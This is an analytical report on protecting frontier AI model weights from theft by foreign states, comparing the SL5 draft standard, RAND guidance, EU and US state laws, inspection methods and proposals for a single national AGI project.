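Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the Task Force's first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with advice from about 100 engineers and security specialists, some from frontier developers. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The June update has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security.

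SL5 is much harder to reach than SL3, even though its list of measures is shorter. The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. A company would have to add them to the hundreds of ordinary controls that very secure organisations already use.

### Filling in the blanks

Both standards adapt NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the same US agency that wrote the 110 requirements for defence contractors. Many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain commands but lets the organisation decide which ones.

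The SL5 draft requires two people to approve operations on the weights of the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone with the highest level of vetting. The company can enforce dual approval by splitting a secret key between the two people, so that neither can act alone.

Companies that already use the catalogue can see exactly what would change. But Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to decide which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5, so two developers could follow the same standard and protect equivalent models very differently. A state would then steal the model from the developer with the higher threshold, so the standard would also need to set a common threshold.

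In a separate list of measures for AI systems, RAND recommends encrypting the weights and limiting access to authorised staff by role. Even these basic measures could make a difference, because developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. A thief could then get the weights by stealing a laptop, without breaking into a data centre.

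### Where SL5 would keep the weights

The SL5 draft confines all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no internet connection. There, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The company can use computers in an enclave to train, run or study the model, but these computers have as little software as possible and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and try out code in an enclave, so they run their experiments on the rest of the network, which has no direct access to the weights.

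The most distinctive control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is a concrete form of Brundage's idea of letting answers out while keeping the weights in. The limit should work even if an intruder has secretly taken over the computers inside.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes in all, and the connection allows 10 kilobytes a second. A thief using the whole connection would need 6.3 years to copy the model. If he first shortened each weight to four bits, as someone did with Miqu, he would need 1.6 years and get a slightly worse copy. Open-weight models would probably have overtaken it by then, so the limit only has to delay theft until the model is outdated.

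At about four bytes a token, the same connection could carry 2,500 tokens of answers a second. That might be enough for a team of researchers, especially if the enclave sent out only the model's conclusions and not its long working notes. A popular public service would need far more capacity. If it sent customers a million tokens a second, the connection would have to carry four megabytes a second, and a thief could use it to take the full model in under six days.

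Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. They designed the standard mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, which might get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The network they specify has no publicly accessible parts, so neither a developer nor the cloud hosts that distribute its model could sell access to it over the internet and still meet the draft.

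The enclaves also make it harder to train one model across several sites. The draft bans direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Training normally requires sites to exchange updates far more often than staff could carry drives. The drafters speculatively suggest a form of training that exchanges updates by drive once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

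### People, buildings and chips

The SL5 draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. All of them fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and those in the top two levels are also interviewed about their character and reliability. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

Two-person rules help most when few people have access. Suppose a company has 50 custodians and each independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one of them does is 39%, and the chance that at least two do is 9%. With ten custodians, the chances fall to 9.6% and 0.4%. The chance of having at least two would be higher if a spy recruited colleagues.

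A company can't search government intelligence files when it vets somebody, and the drafters aren't sure that private vetting is good enough for SL5. They think companies may need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also say privacy law in California and Illinois may make it harder to monitor staff, and they haven't settled how to vet people from other countries.

The rules for buildings come from the ones US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Wireless devices are banned. Computers give off faint radio signals that a spy might be able to read, so the racks holding the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts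 a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

The chips have to protect the model even from the computer they are plugged into. Each must hold its own keys, block the rest of the computer from its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but they depend partly on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim they protect against physical attacks.

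An attacker could still extract the weights from a chip that runs only approved code by running individually harmless operations in a sequence that leaks them. The drafters suggest having the chip check the whole sequence, or combining many operations into one program that the company has tested as a unit. They don't yet know whether either method would work for everything developers do with their models.

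### Time, money and government help

Chip designers have to include these protections before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers years earlier. Data centres have similar lead times. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that some features can't be added later. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new facilities, so each year without a standard means more buildings that may never be able to meet one.

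The Task Force proposes doing the slow work first, so that developers can reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it, without working under all its restrictions before then. This would reduce the burden of preparing too early. But if a developer waited until it had a dangerous model before tightening its security, a state could have up to six months to steal the model while the weaker protections were still in place.

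Some of the technology has advanced since RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development. But in August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed an SL5 facility that builders could start immediately using proven technology. The design would divide the system into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended.

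This applies only to inference, or running a finished model. The software in an SL5 facility stays fixed, few people can enter and connections to the outside are very limited, so RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency services and trials rather than general use. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code. A developer could run its best model in an SL5 facility and still have the weights stolen from the less secure place where it trained the model.

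RAND recommends detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so calling the design buildable doesn't mean that anyone has built it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, had earlier proposed the same order of work in an essay on a national AI security programme, starting with a feasibility study, followed by small inference sites and then full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the large sites and run them with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

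If companies were spending $300 billion a year on data centres, a $30 billion programme would equal 10% of one year's investment, which is expensive but affordable for the industry as a whole. But IFP also wants intelligence agencies to warn developers about planned thefts and to give key employees clearances, and companies can't buy either of these.

SL5 also depends on supply chains that the United States doesn't control. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report's prediction that China will delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thinks the US is close to superintelligence. If that happened, a programme with a deadline of 2028 or 2029 would have little time to find other suppliers.

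### How each standard would affect the argument

Universal SL3 would make the weakest holders more secure, but not enough to stop a leading state, whereas universal SL5 might. The table uses invented numbers to show what this could mean for three holders whose models are equally useful. It assumes that theft attempts are independent and that criminals have a 40% chance of stealing a holder's weights at SL2, 5% at SL3 and 1% at SL5. For a top-priority state operation, the chances are 90%, 60% and 3%.

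| Security of the three holders | Criminals try all three | State tries one | State tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at SL3, one at SL2 | 46% | 90% | 98% |
| All at SL3 | 14% | 60% | 94% |
| Two at SL5, one at SL3 | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| All at SL5 | 3% | 3% | 9% |

Bringing the last holder up to SL3 cuts the criminals' chance of getting the weights by more than two-thirds, but it hardly affects the chance of a state that can attack all three. When two of the three then spend heavily to reach SL5, a state with one operation attacks the third, and its chance stays at 60%. That chance falls to 3% when the last holder also reaches SL5. This result is the strongest form of the weakest-developer argument and the best case for requiring SL5 of everyone who has a comparable model.

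Universal SL3 may change less in practice than the first two rows suggest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, estimates that the frontier companies are already at roughly SL3. If so, a common SL3 standard would mainly improve security at cloud hosts, vendors and developers that are only now catching up, though it would also keep the leading companies from falling below that level. But the estimate isn't an audit, and the Effective Altruism Forum post put most companies between SL2 and SL3.

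SL5 has a different gap, because the draft covers models that developers use internally. It could protect the newest model until the developer released it. After that, the developer would need copies outside the SL5 network to serve customers, and a state could try to steal one of those. If the developer released the model after three months of internal use, SL5 would keep it from the state for those three months, and that delay might be very valuable if the model could do AI research. Holders would need a different standard to protect a model already on sale.

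Neither proposal is a standard for SL4, the level in between, but holders might not have to wait for one. Some SL5 controls, such as two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data, don't require new chips or a windowless building. A developer that met SL3 and added these controls would probably be much harder to steal from than one that met SL3 alone, even if its exact level were unclear.

### Shared designs and shared flaws

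A common standard could also give every holder the same weakness if they all buy the same recommended equipment. In the earlier example of three holders, each with a 5% chance of theft, a 10% chance of a shared flaw raised the state's overall chance of success from 14.3% to 22.8%.

The SL5 draft deals with this problem only for connections between buildings. It requires each connection to pass through two encryption devices in sequence, made by different manufacturers. If a state has an independent 10% chance of breaking each device, it has a 1% chance of breaking both. If the same reduction applied to the whole of the three-holder example, the state's overall chance would fall from 22.8% to 15.1%.

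Two brands aren't always independent, because both manufacturers might use the same software library or buy a part from the same factory. NIST also warns that more variety makes systems more complicated, which can lead to mistakes. Few companies supply the best AI chips, so developers can't easily protect themselves against a flaw in Nvidia's chips by running the same model on another company's.

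Standards can reduce the risk by requiring a result rather than a product. A rule that no more than 10 kilobytes a second may leave an enclave would let developers use different devices, so the same flaw would be less likely to open more than one enclave. Inspectors would have to understand more kinds of device, but they would have only a few dozen holders to inspect.

Shared flaws are a weak reason to reject a common standard altogether. Companies already use much of the same software and hardware, and a standard at least gives them a list of what to check. If one developer finds a flaw in a required device, the others know at once that they have it too.

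### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Even perfect security for weights wouldn't protect the methods developers use to train them. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways they could leak, including conversations, conference talks and a glimpse of somebody's screen. The experts it consulted thought approaching staff was highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

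A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect an important idea. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-page summary of the idea would leave an enclave in less than a second, and a researcher could also remember it. Switching off a stolen password doesn't help either once somebody has understood the idea.

These methods are valuable. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate still held, a company that stole methods eight months ahead of its own could train an equally good model with half the computing power. A state that found every developer's weights too well protected might therefore try to recruit the developers' researchers instead.

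Seeking a developer's secret methods instead of its weights would be target substitution. The weakest-developer argument applies here too, since several companies may have discovered similar methods and the state could approach whichever employee at any of them was most willing to talk. A standard that covered only weights would leave this route open.

A state that stole only the methods would still be at a disadvantage, because it would need chips, data and time to train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. It may also miss a detail that the original team thought too obvious to write down. A thief can sometimes learn about the methods from the weights, so protecting the weights also protects part of the know-how.

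RAND proposes five levels of security for insights, to match the five for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, as well as programmes to detect disloyal employees. RAND thinks developers could start on both now. The top two levels might involve isolated workplaces, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

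The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people understand a whole method. This slows research more than securing the weights, because researchers rarely need a copy of the weights but constantly need to discuss ideas. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights. A common standard could do the same, as long as nobody mistook it for protection of the whole research programme.

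### How outsiders could check

Compliance with either standard wouldn't prove that a state couldn't steal the weights. A company might write every required procedure but not follow them all, or it might follow them all and still lose the weights to an unforeseen method of attack. The SL5 draft describes itself as preliminary and acknowledges that existing tools can't reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

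The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also lets a company certify its own buildings. Its chief security officer or site security manager fills the role of the government official who would approve a room for classified work. They list as an open question whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. The record of self-assessment among defence contractors suggests that it wouldn't be enough.

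Outside inspectors could check several things more directly:

| Claim | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the enclave slowly | Send a large test file and time it | The building has another connection |
| The chips run only approved software | Ask them for signed proof of what they are running | The state has the manufacturer's signing key |
| Two people approve each operation on the weights | Try to do it with one person's login, and compare the logs with the staff rota | The two people are working together |
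| The room blocks radio signals | Put a transmitter inside and measure outside | Somebody opens or damages the shielding later |
| No other copies exist | Trace every copy from training onwards in logs that nobody can secretly alter | Somebody made a copy before the logging began |

The last claim is the hardest to verify. Signed proof from a thousand chips can't rule out a forgotten backup elsewhere. An enclave makes this easier, since weights could leave it in bulk only on physical drives, which inspectors could count. Inspectors would have much more trouble with a developer that had already sent copies to several hosts and let researchers keep others on laptops.

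Realistic attacks are a better test of the whole system. IFP recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command try to break into the most important AI systems every three months. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical entry and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login to imitate a spy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also calls for intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, along with private specialists who would try to poison the models.

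A few failed test attacks would be weak evidence that a developer is secure. If testers had a 20% chance of success in each quarterly test, they would still fail all four in a year 41% of the time. Over three years, the chance of failing every test would fall to 7%, but the developer would have changed its systems many times by then. Inspectors would learn more from how far each attack got and how soon the staff noticed it.

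Inspections also create security risks. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) analyses the threats from letting outside evaluators work with advanced models. A foreign state would have good reason to recruit an inspector who visited every frontier developer. The SL5 rules would at least require an escort for anyone without the highest vetting. An inspector can also time a test file or examine a log without being able to copy the weights.

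Publishing the detailed results would be a mistake, because a state could use a public ranking to choose which holder to attack. Inspectors could instead report failures privately to a regulator, with a deadline for fixing them. The regulator would also need the power to stop a holder from keeping the weights if it missed the deadline. Otherwise, the weights would stay with the holder that inspectors had found to be the least secure.

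## Whom the law binds, and to what level of security

As of late November 2026, none of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI in Europe and the United States required developers to secure their weights against a foreign state. The European Union comes closest. It requires developers to protect the most advanced models adequately, but largely lets each company decide which attackers to prepare for. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a security policy and follow it.

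A law that requires developers to publish a security policy and follow it is much weaker than one that requires them to reach a set level of security. Suppose one developer promises SL4 and achieves it, while another promises SL2 and achieves that. Both comply with the first kind of law, but a state can still steal weights from the developer at SL2. The published policies may even help the state choose which one to attack.

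### The European Union

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers should protect model weights, and they can use it to show that they comply.

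Each company that signs must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list doesn't name states. A developer would have to include a foreign intelligence service if it expected one to attack, but each developer decides for itself which attackers to expect.

The Code is more specific about the measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt those copies, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might get access. At least every six months, they review which people and software can access the weights. A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The register is particularly useful against the weakest-developer problem because a developer can't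 protect or delete a copy it has forgotten.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer must report its security goal and protections to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. It must also explain how far the protections match guidance such as RAND's. The Code calls for outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, which the developer initially judges for itself. The AI Office could still object to a low goal, because following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has met the Act's requirement.

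The Code exempts a model from these requirements if it is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense because nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than one they can download. The exemption is narrower than Google's condition about competitors, since a competitor's poor security doesn't exempt other developers until the competitor's weights are public.

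It is less clear how a company should decide that its model is inferior. Claude Haiku 5.5's overall score fell below the open-weight baseline when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a lower overall score were enough, Anthropic could have stopped protecting Haiku that day, even if Haiku was still better at something dangerous. Similarly, if a thief published the weights of the world's second-best model, the developers of every weaker model could argue that they no longer had to protect theirs.

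The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weights. Meta refused to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), although signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The list includes no leading Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

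The three developers that clearly had the most valuable closed models in autumn 2026 had all accepted the Code. But the Act may not cover a model that a company keeps to itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to protect a model throughout its development, but a developer that never offered its best model in Europe might have no legal duty there to protect it, even though a state might want that model most.

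### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), use the same core template. Companies must publish a security policy if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

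SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, including weight security (Mayer Brown, 2025). The text of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate website lists "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" as a required subject. The practices must guard against anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or move the weights without permission, including a spy or a foreign intelligence service. But the law doesn't specify how capable a spy the practices must stop, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak practices.

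"Unreleased model weights" is also ambiguous. It could mean any weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model it sells through an interface, or only the weights of models that aren't yet on sale. The first reading makes more sense as a defence against theft, because a developer usually has to make more copies of the weights once it starts selling a model.

Companies must also follow the policies they publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its policy (California Legislature). Breaking the policy can lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they examined the policies of 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate"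 for important decisions. A regulator would have trouble proving that a company had broken such a promise, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

The public may not see the whole policy either. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of a company's defences would help a thief, but it makes a policy harder for outsiders to judge.

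These laws also do little to make companies report thefts. New York counts stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and California uses the same test. If a state quietly copied a model and hurt nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that rule. When an incident qualifies, New York normally allows 72 hours to report it and California allows 15 days. A report made only after somebody has died or been hurt would usually come too late to warn the other holders.

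The EU Code does better here because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. But the other developers benefit only if the AI Office warns them.

The three states differ most in who checks compliance. Akerman, a law firm, says that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own policy. New York has since started to create one. A new state office will oversee the large developers and review their policies with a research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

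Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but a developer meets it by filing information and paying its share of the costs, without having to prove that its weights are secure.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company does what its policy promises, which is better than taking its word, but they won't judge whether the policy is strong enough. A company that promises SL2 could pass every audit even if a leading state could easily steal its weights.

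Fines are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If better security cost $100 million, even 30 repeat violations at the maximum would cost less. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

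### Federal purchasing rules and voluntary promises

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including the weights, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. Its coverage of hosts is an advantage over the state laws. But by late November 2026 the Pentagon seems not to have issued a final contract rule, and it had suspended much of its certification scheme for other contractors.

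Such a rule would help most if it covered every copy of a model the Pentagon buys. If it covered only the Pentagon's own copy, a state could steal the same weights from a server that handles ordinary customers.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Press accounts mention no required level of weight security. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the leading models through their clouds, did not sign it.

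An earlier executive order also created a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power a model must use before the scheme applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The federal government can be much more forceful with a single company. Its June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ended after Anthropic added safeguards, as the *Washington Examiner* noted alongside Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). This shows the government can get changes quickly, but an order to one developer doesn't stop a thief from trying the others.

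| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it requires for weights | Against whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market | "Adequate" protection | Not specified in Article 55 | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | A set of measures that meets the company's own goal | Non-state attackers, insiders and others the company expects | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
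| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published policy, which the company must follow | Any internal or external party, with no level of ability given | No routine outside check |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers active in the state | The same, plus registration | The same | A state office, with help from a research centre |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | The same | The same | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
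| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Contractors that develop or host AI for the Pentagon | Standards that the Pentagon has yet to put into contracts | For the Pentagon to decide | The Pentagon |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No known level | Not specified | An external auditor |

### Holders and attackers outside the rules

Cloud hosts are the largest gap in the state laws' coverage of companies that hold frontier weights. The laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model or starts to, so a company that only stores another developer's weights has no duty to publish a policy for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, but their policies for those models don't have to cover Claude or GPT.

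The EU Act covers the model's physical infrastructure, which should include a host's data centre. The duty falls on the developer, who has to get the host's cooperation by contract. This might work for Anthropic, a huge Amazon customer, but a small developer would have less influence over its host. The voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers outside providers more directly. Under the Code, a developer should investigate any provider it works with and make sure that the provider follows the Code too. A binding version of that rule would extend the developer's standard to its hosts and vendors.

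Small developers can also escape the main duties in the state laws. A new company with billions from investors but no sales could train one of the world's best models and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold, unless it belonged to a larger group. It might also be the least secure holder, because it would have had less time to build its defences. So revenue is a poor guide to whose weights need protection. The EU's comparison with the best downloadable model has its difficulties, but it is closer to what a thief cares about.

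Foreign developers are a smaller gap in the law than they might appear. Crowell & Moring note that the US state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A US state government would struggle to inspect a data centre in China, but most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so there is no need to steal them. The gap would grow if a Chinese company built a model as good as the best American ones and kept the weights private. American and European laws could do little to stop another country from stealing those weights.

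The most important omission is a firm requirement to defend against governments, the attackers in the weakest-developer argument. The Code requires companies to plan for non-state attackers and insiders, but for governments only if the companies expect to be attacked by them. The state laws don't set a required level of security against any attacker. All the large developers could obey these laws, and a leading intelligence agency could still steal weights from every one of them.

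### Khanna's letters and the House report

Congress has little public information about how often states try to steal weights. On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get unlawful access to their weights, and asked about their defences, Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

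Khanna warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model. That probably overstates the effect of one theft, since China would still have far fewer chips and the stolen model would soon be outdated. But his request was useful, because if the companies gave comparable answers, Congress could see whether attackers move from one developer to another, the part of the argument with the least public evidence.

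None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, and no reply seems to have become public since. As a member of the minority, Khanna couldn't compel one on his own. He also didn't write to Amazon or Microsoft, although the senators had written to both in April. A state could have tried to steal OpenAI's weights from a company hosting them without OpenAI finding out.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on a related problem. Its five main findings concern Chinese open-weight models, including how far they depend on abilities extracted from American ones, and none concerns stolen weights. The report also recommends sharing more information about threats and strengthening defences, which could help against both distillation and theft.

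### Why make a level binding

The strongest reason is that each developer's security does more good when the others are secure, as in the earlier example with three holders. A law can require every holder to improve security at the same time, whereas a developer can only improve its own.

A law would also remove the main excuse for delaying SL4. If it required SL4 of everyone with a comparable model, neither Google nor Anthropic would have to wait for the other or worry about bearing the cost alone.

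Supporters of SB 53 made a similar case in the bill's press release, on the California State Senate website, arguing that the bill turns voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". This is only partly true for weight security. Every large developer has to publish a policy, but one developer can promise much less than another.

Voluntary policies could also be much better. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much higher scores already seem feasible. The scores cover risk management in general and are based on what companies wrote, so they don't measure how hard it is to steal anyone's weights. The researchers also found that several companies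 judge their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A national standard would spare companies from following many different laws. But if Congress copied the state laws unchanged, it would create a national duty to publish a policy, and the least secure developer could leave its security much as it is.

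### Objections to a binding level

Cost alone is a weak objection to stronger security for the leading developers, which spend billions on computing power. The loss of research time is a more serious one. If stronger security slowed American developers by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner uses, they would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. They would all slow down together, so none would fall behind another, but Chinese developers wouldn't have to slow down.

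That loss is justified only if the law prevents a larger expected loss from theft. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, a law that set research back by 1.2 months a year would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 18 percentage points to be worthwhile. On the invented figures in the previous section, bringing the last holder up to SL3 would fail this test against a state that attacked all three holders, because the chance of theft would fall only from 98% to 94%. Moving everyone from SL3 to SL5 would pass easily, because the chance would fall from 94% to 9%, and it would still pass if research slowed by 40%.

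This estimate counts only the lead over China, not the harm a thief could do with the model, which would strengthen the case for a law. It also treats a stolen lead as lost for a full year, so the case would be weaker if the developer soon pulled ahead again. On this estimate, a modest standard may not be worth a large slowdown if its only purpose is to stop a leading state. It could still be worthwhile against criminals, and many basic measures hardly slow research.

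Smaller firms have a better case on cost, because a start-up might not be able to afford the security of a company a hundred times its size, and a strict law could leave the market to the largest developers. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by applying the standard only to models above the open-weight baseline. The Code also lets small firms give less detail in their reports, but it doesn't exempt their weights. A start-up that did reach the frontier could rent space at a secure host, whereas exempting it because of its size would make it the obvious place to steal from.

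Fixed rules also go out of date, as the Pentagon's list of controls did, and the computing threshold in the state laws could too. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, then just over eight months after a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could match it with fewer than the threshold of 10²⁶. The threshold could also cover too many models. Only a handful exceeded it when Crowell & Moring wrote, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which might be well behind the frontier by then.

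A law would last longer if it specified which attackers developers must withstand but not the methods they must use. For instance, it could require developers to withstand the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, and a regulator could update the recommended measures every year. The Code already lets companies choose equivalent measures, but it also lets them choose which attackers to defend against. Lawmakers would only have to specify the attackers to turn the EU's approach into a common level of security.

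They would also have to allow time. No developer could reach SL5 by next month, so a government that tried to enforce such a deadline would have to halt frontier AI development or exempt everyone. A fixed date two or three years away, with SL3 required much sooner, would give developers time to obtain suitable chips and buildings. Until then, a state could still steal frontier weights from developers that were meeting every deadline.

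## Fewer holders: one national project and fewer copies

A government could also answer the weakest-developer argument by reducing the number of places a thief could steal weights from. The most drastic way is to merge the leading companies' most advanced work into one project. Developers could take milder steps on their own, such as keeping their best weights at fewer sites or giving copies to fewer partners.

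Most proposals for a merger concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

### The security case for a merger

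Aschenbrenner argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that security alone justifies a government project. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights once stealing them becomes the top priority of China's main spy agency. A government can vet staff more thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases.

He thinks the developers, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He doesn't expect the government to nationalise the companies outright. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether this is a good idea, describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control how scarce supplies are distributed. By taking most of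 the computing power, the government might stop frontier training elsewhere without buying any companies. Lawyers could contest this, especially if Congress hadn't approved it.

A merger would leave no second American developer with lower security standards, and counter-intelligence staff could concentrate on one organisation. A commenter on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* illustrated the benefit with invented numbers. If a state had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, dividing its effort among three projects might reduce its chance to 33% at each, but it would have a 70% chance of getting at least one model.

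The commenter also pointed out that companies differ in how much they care about security. If the chances of theft at three companies were 30%, 50% and 70%, a state that could attempt only one theft would target the company at 70%. If a single government project with average security replaced all three, the state's chance of success would fall to 50%.

A government might not do even that well. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI laboratory, notes that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the secrecy worked far better against the public than against the Soviet Union, whose spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US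 government.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer, and warns that securing a national project wouldn't be easy. If the claim is right, merging the developers' staff into one project could bring the spies in too.

### A larger prize

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, argues against merging Western projects into one. Forethought accepts that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more resources to protect them. But a rival might attack it harder, and might start before the defences were ready. Forethought can't tell whether the added security would outweigh the added threat.

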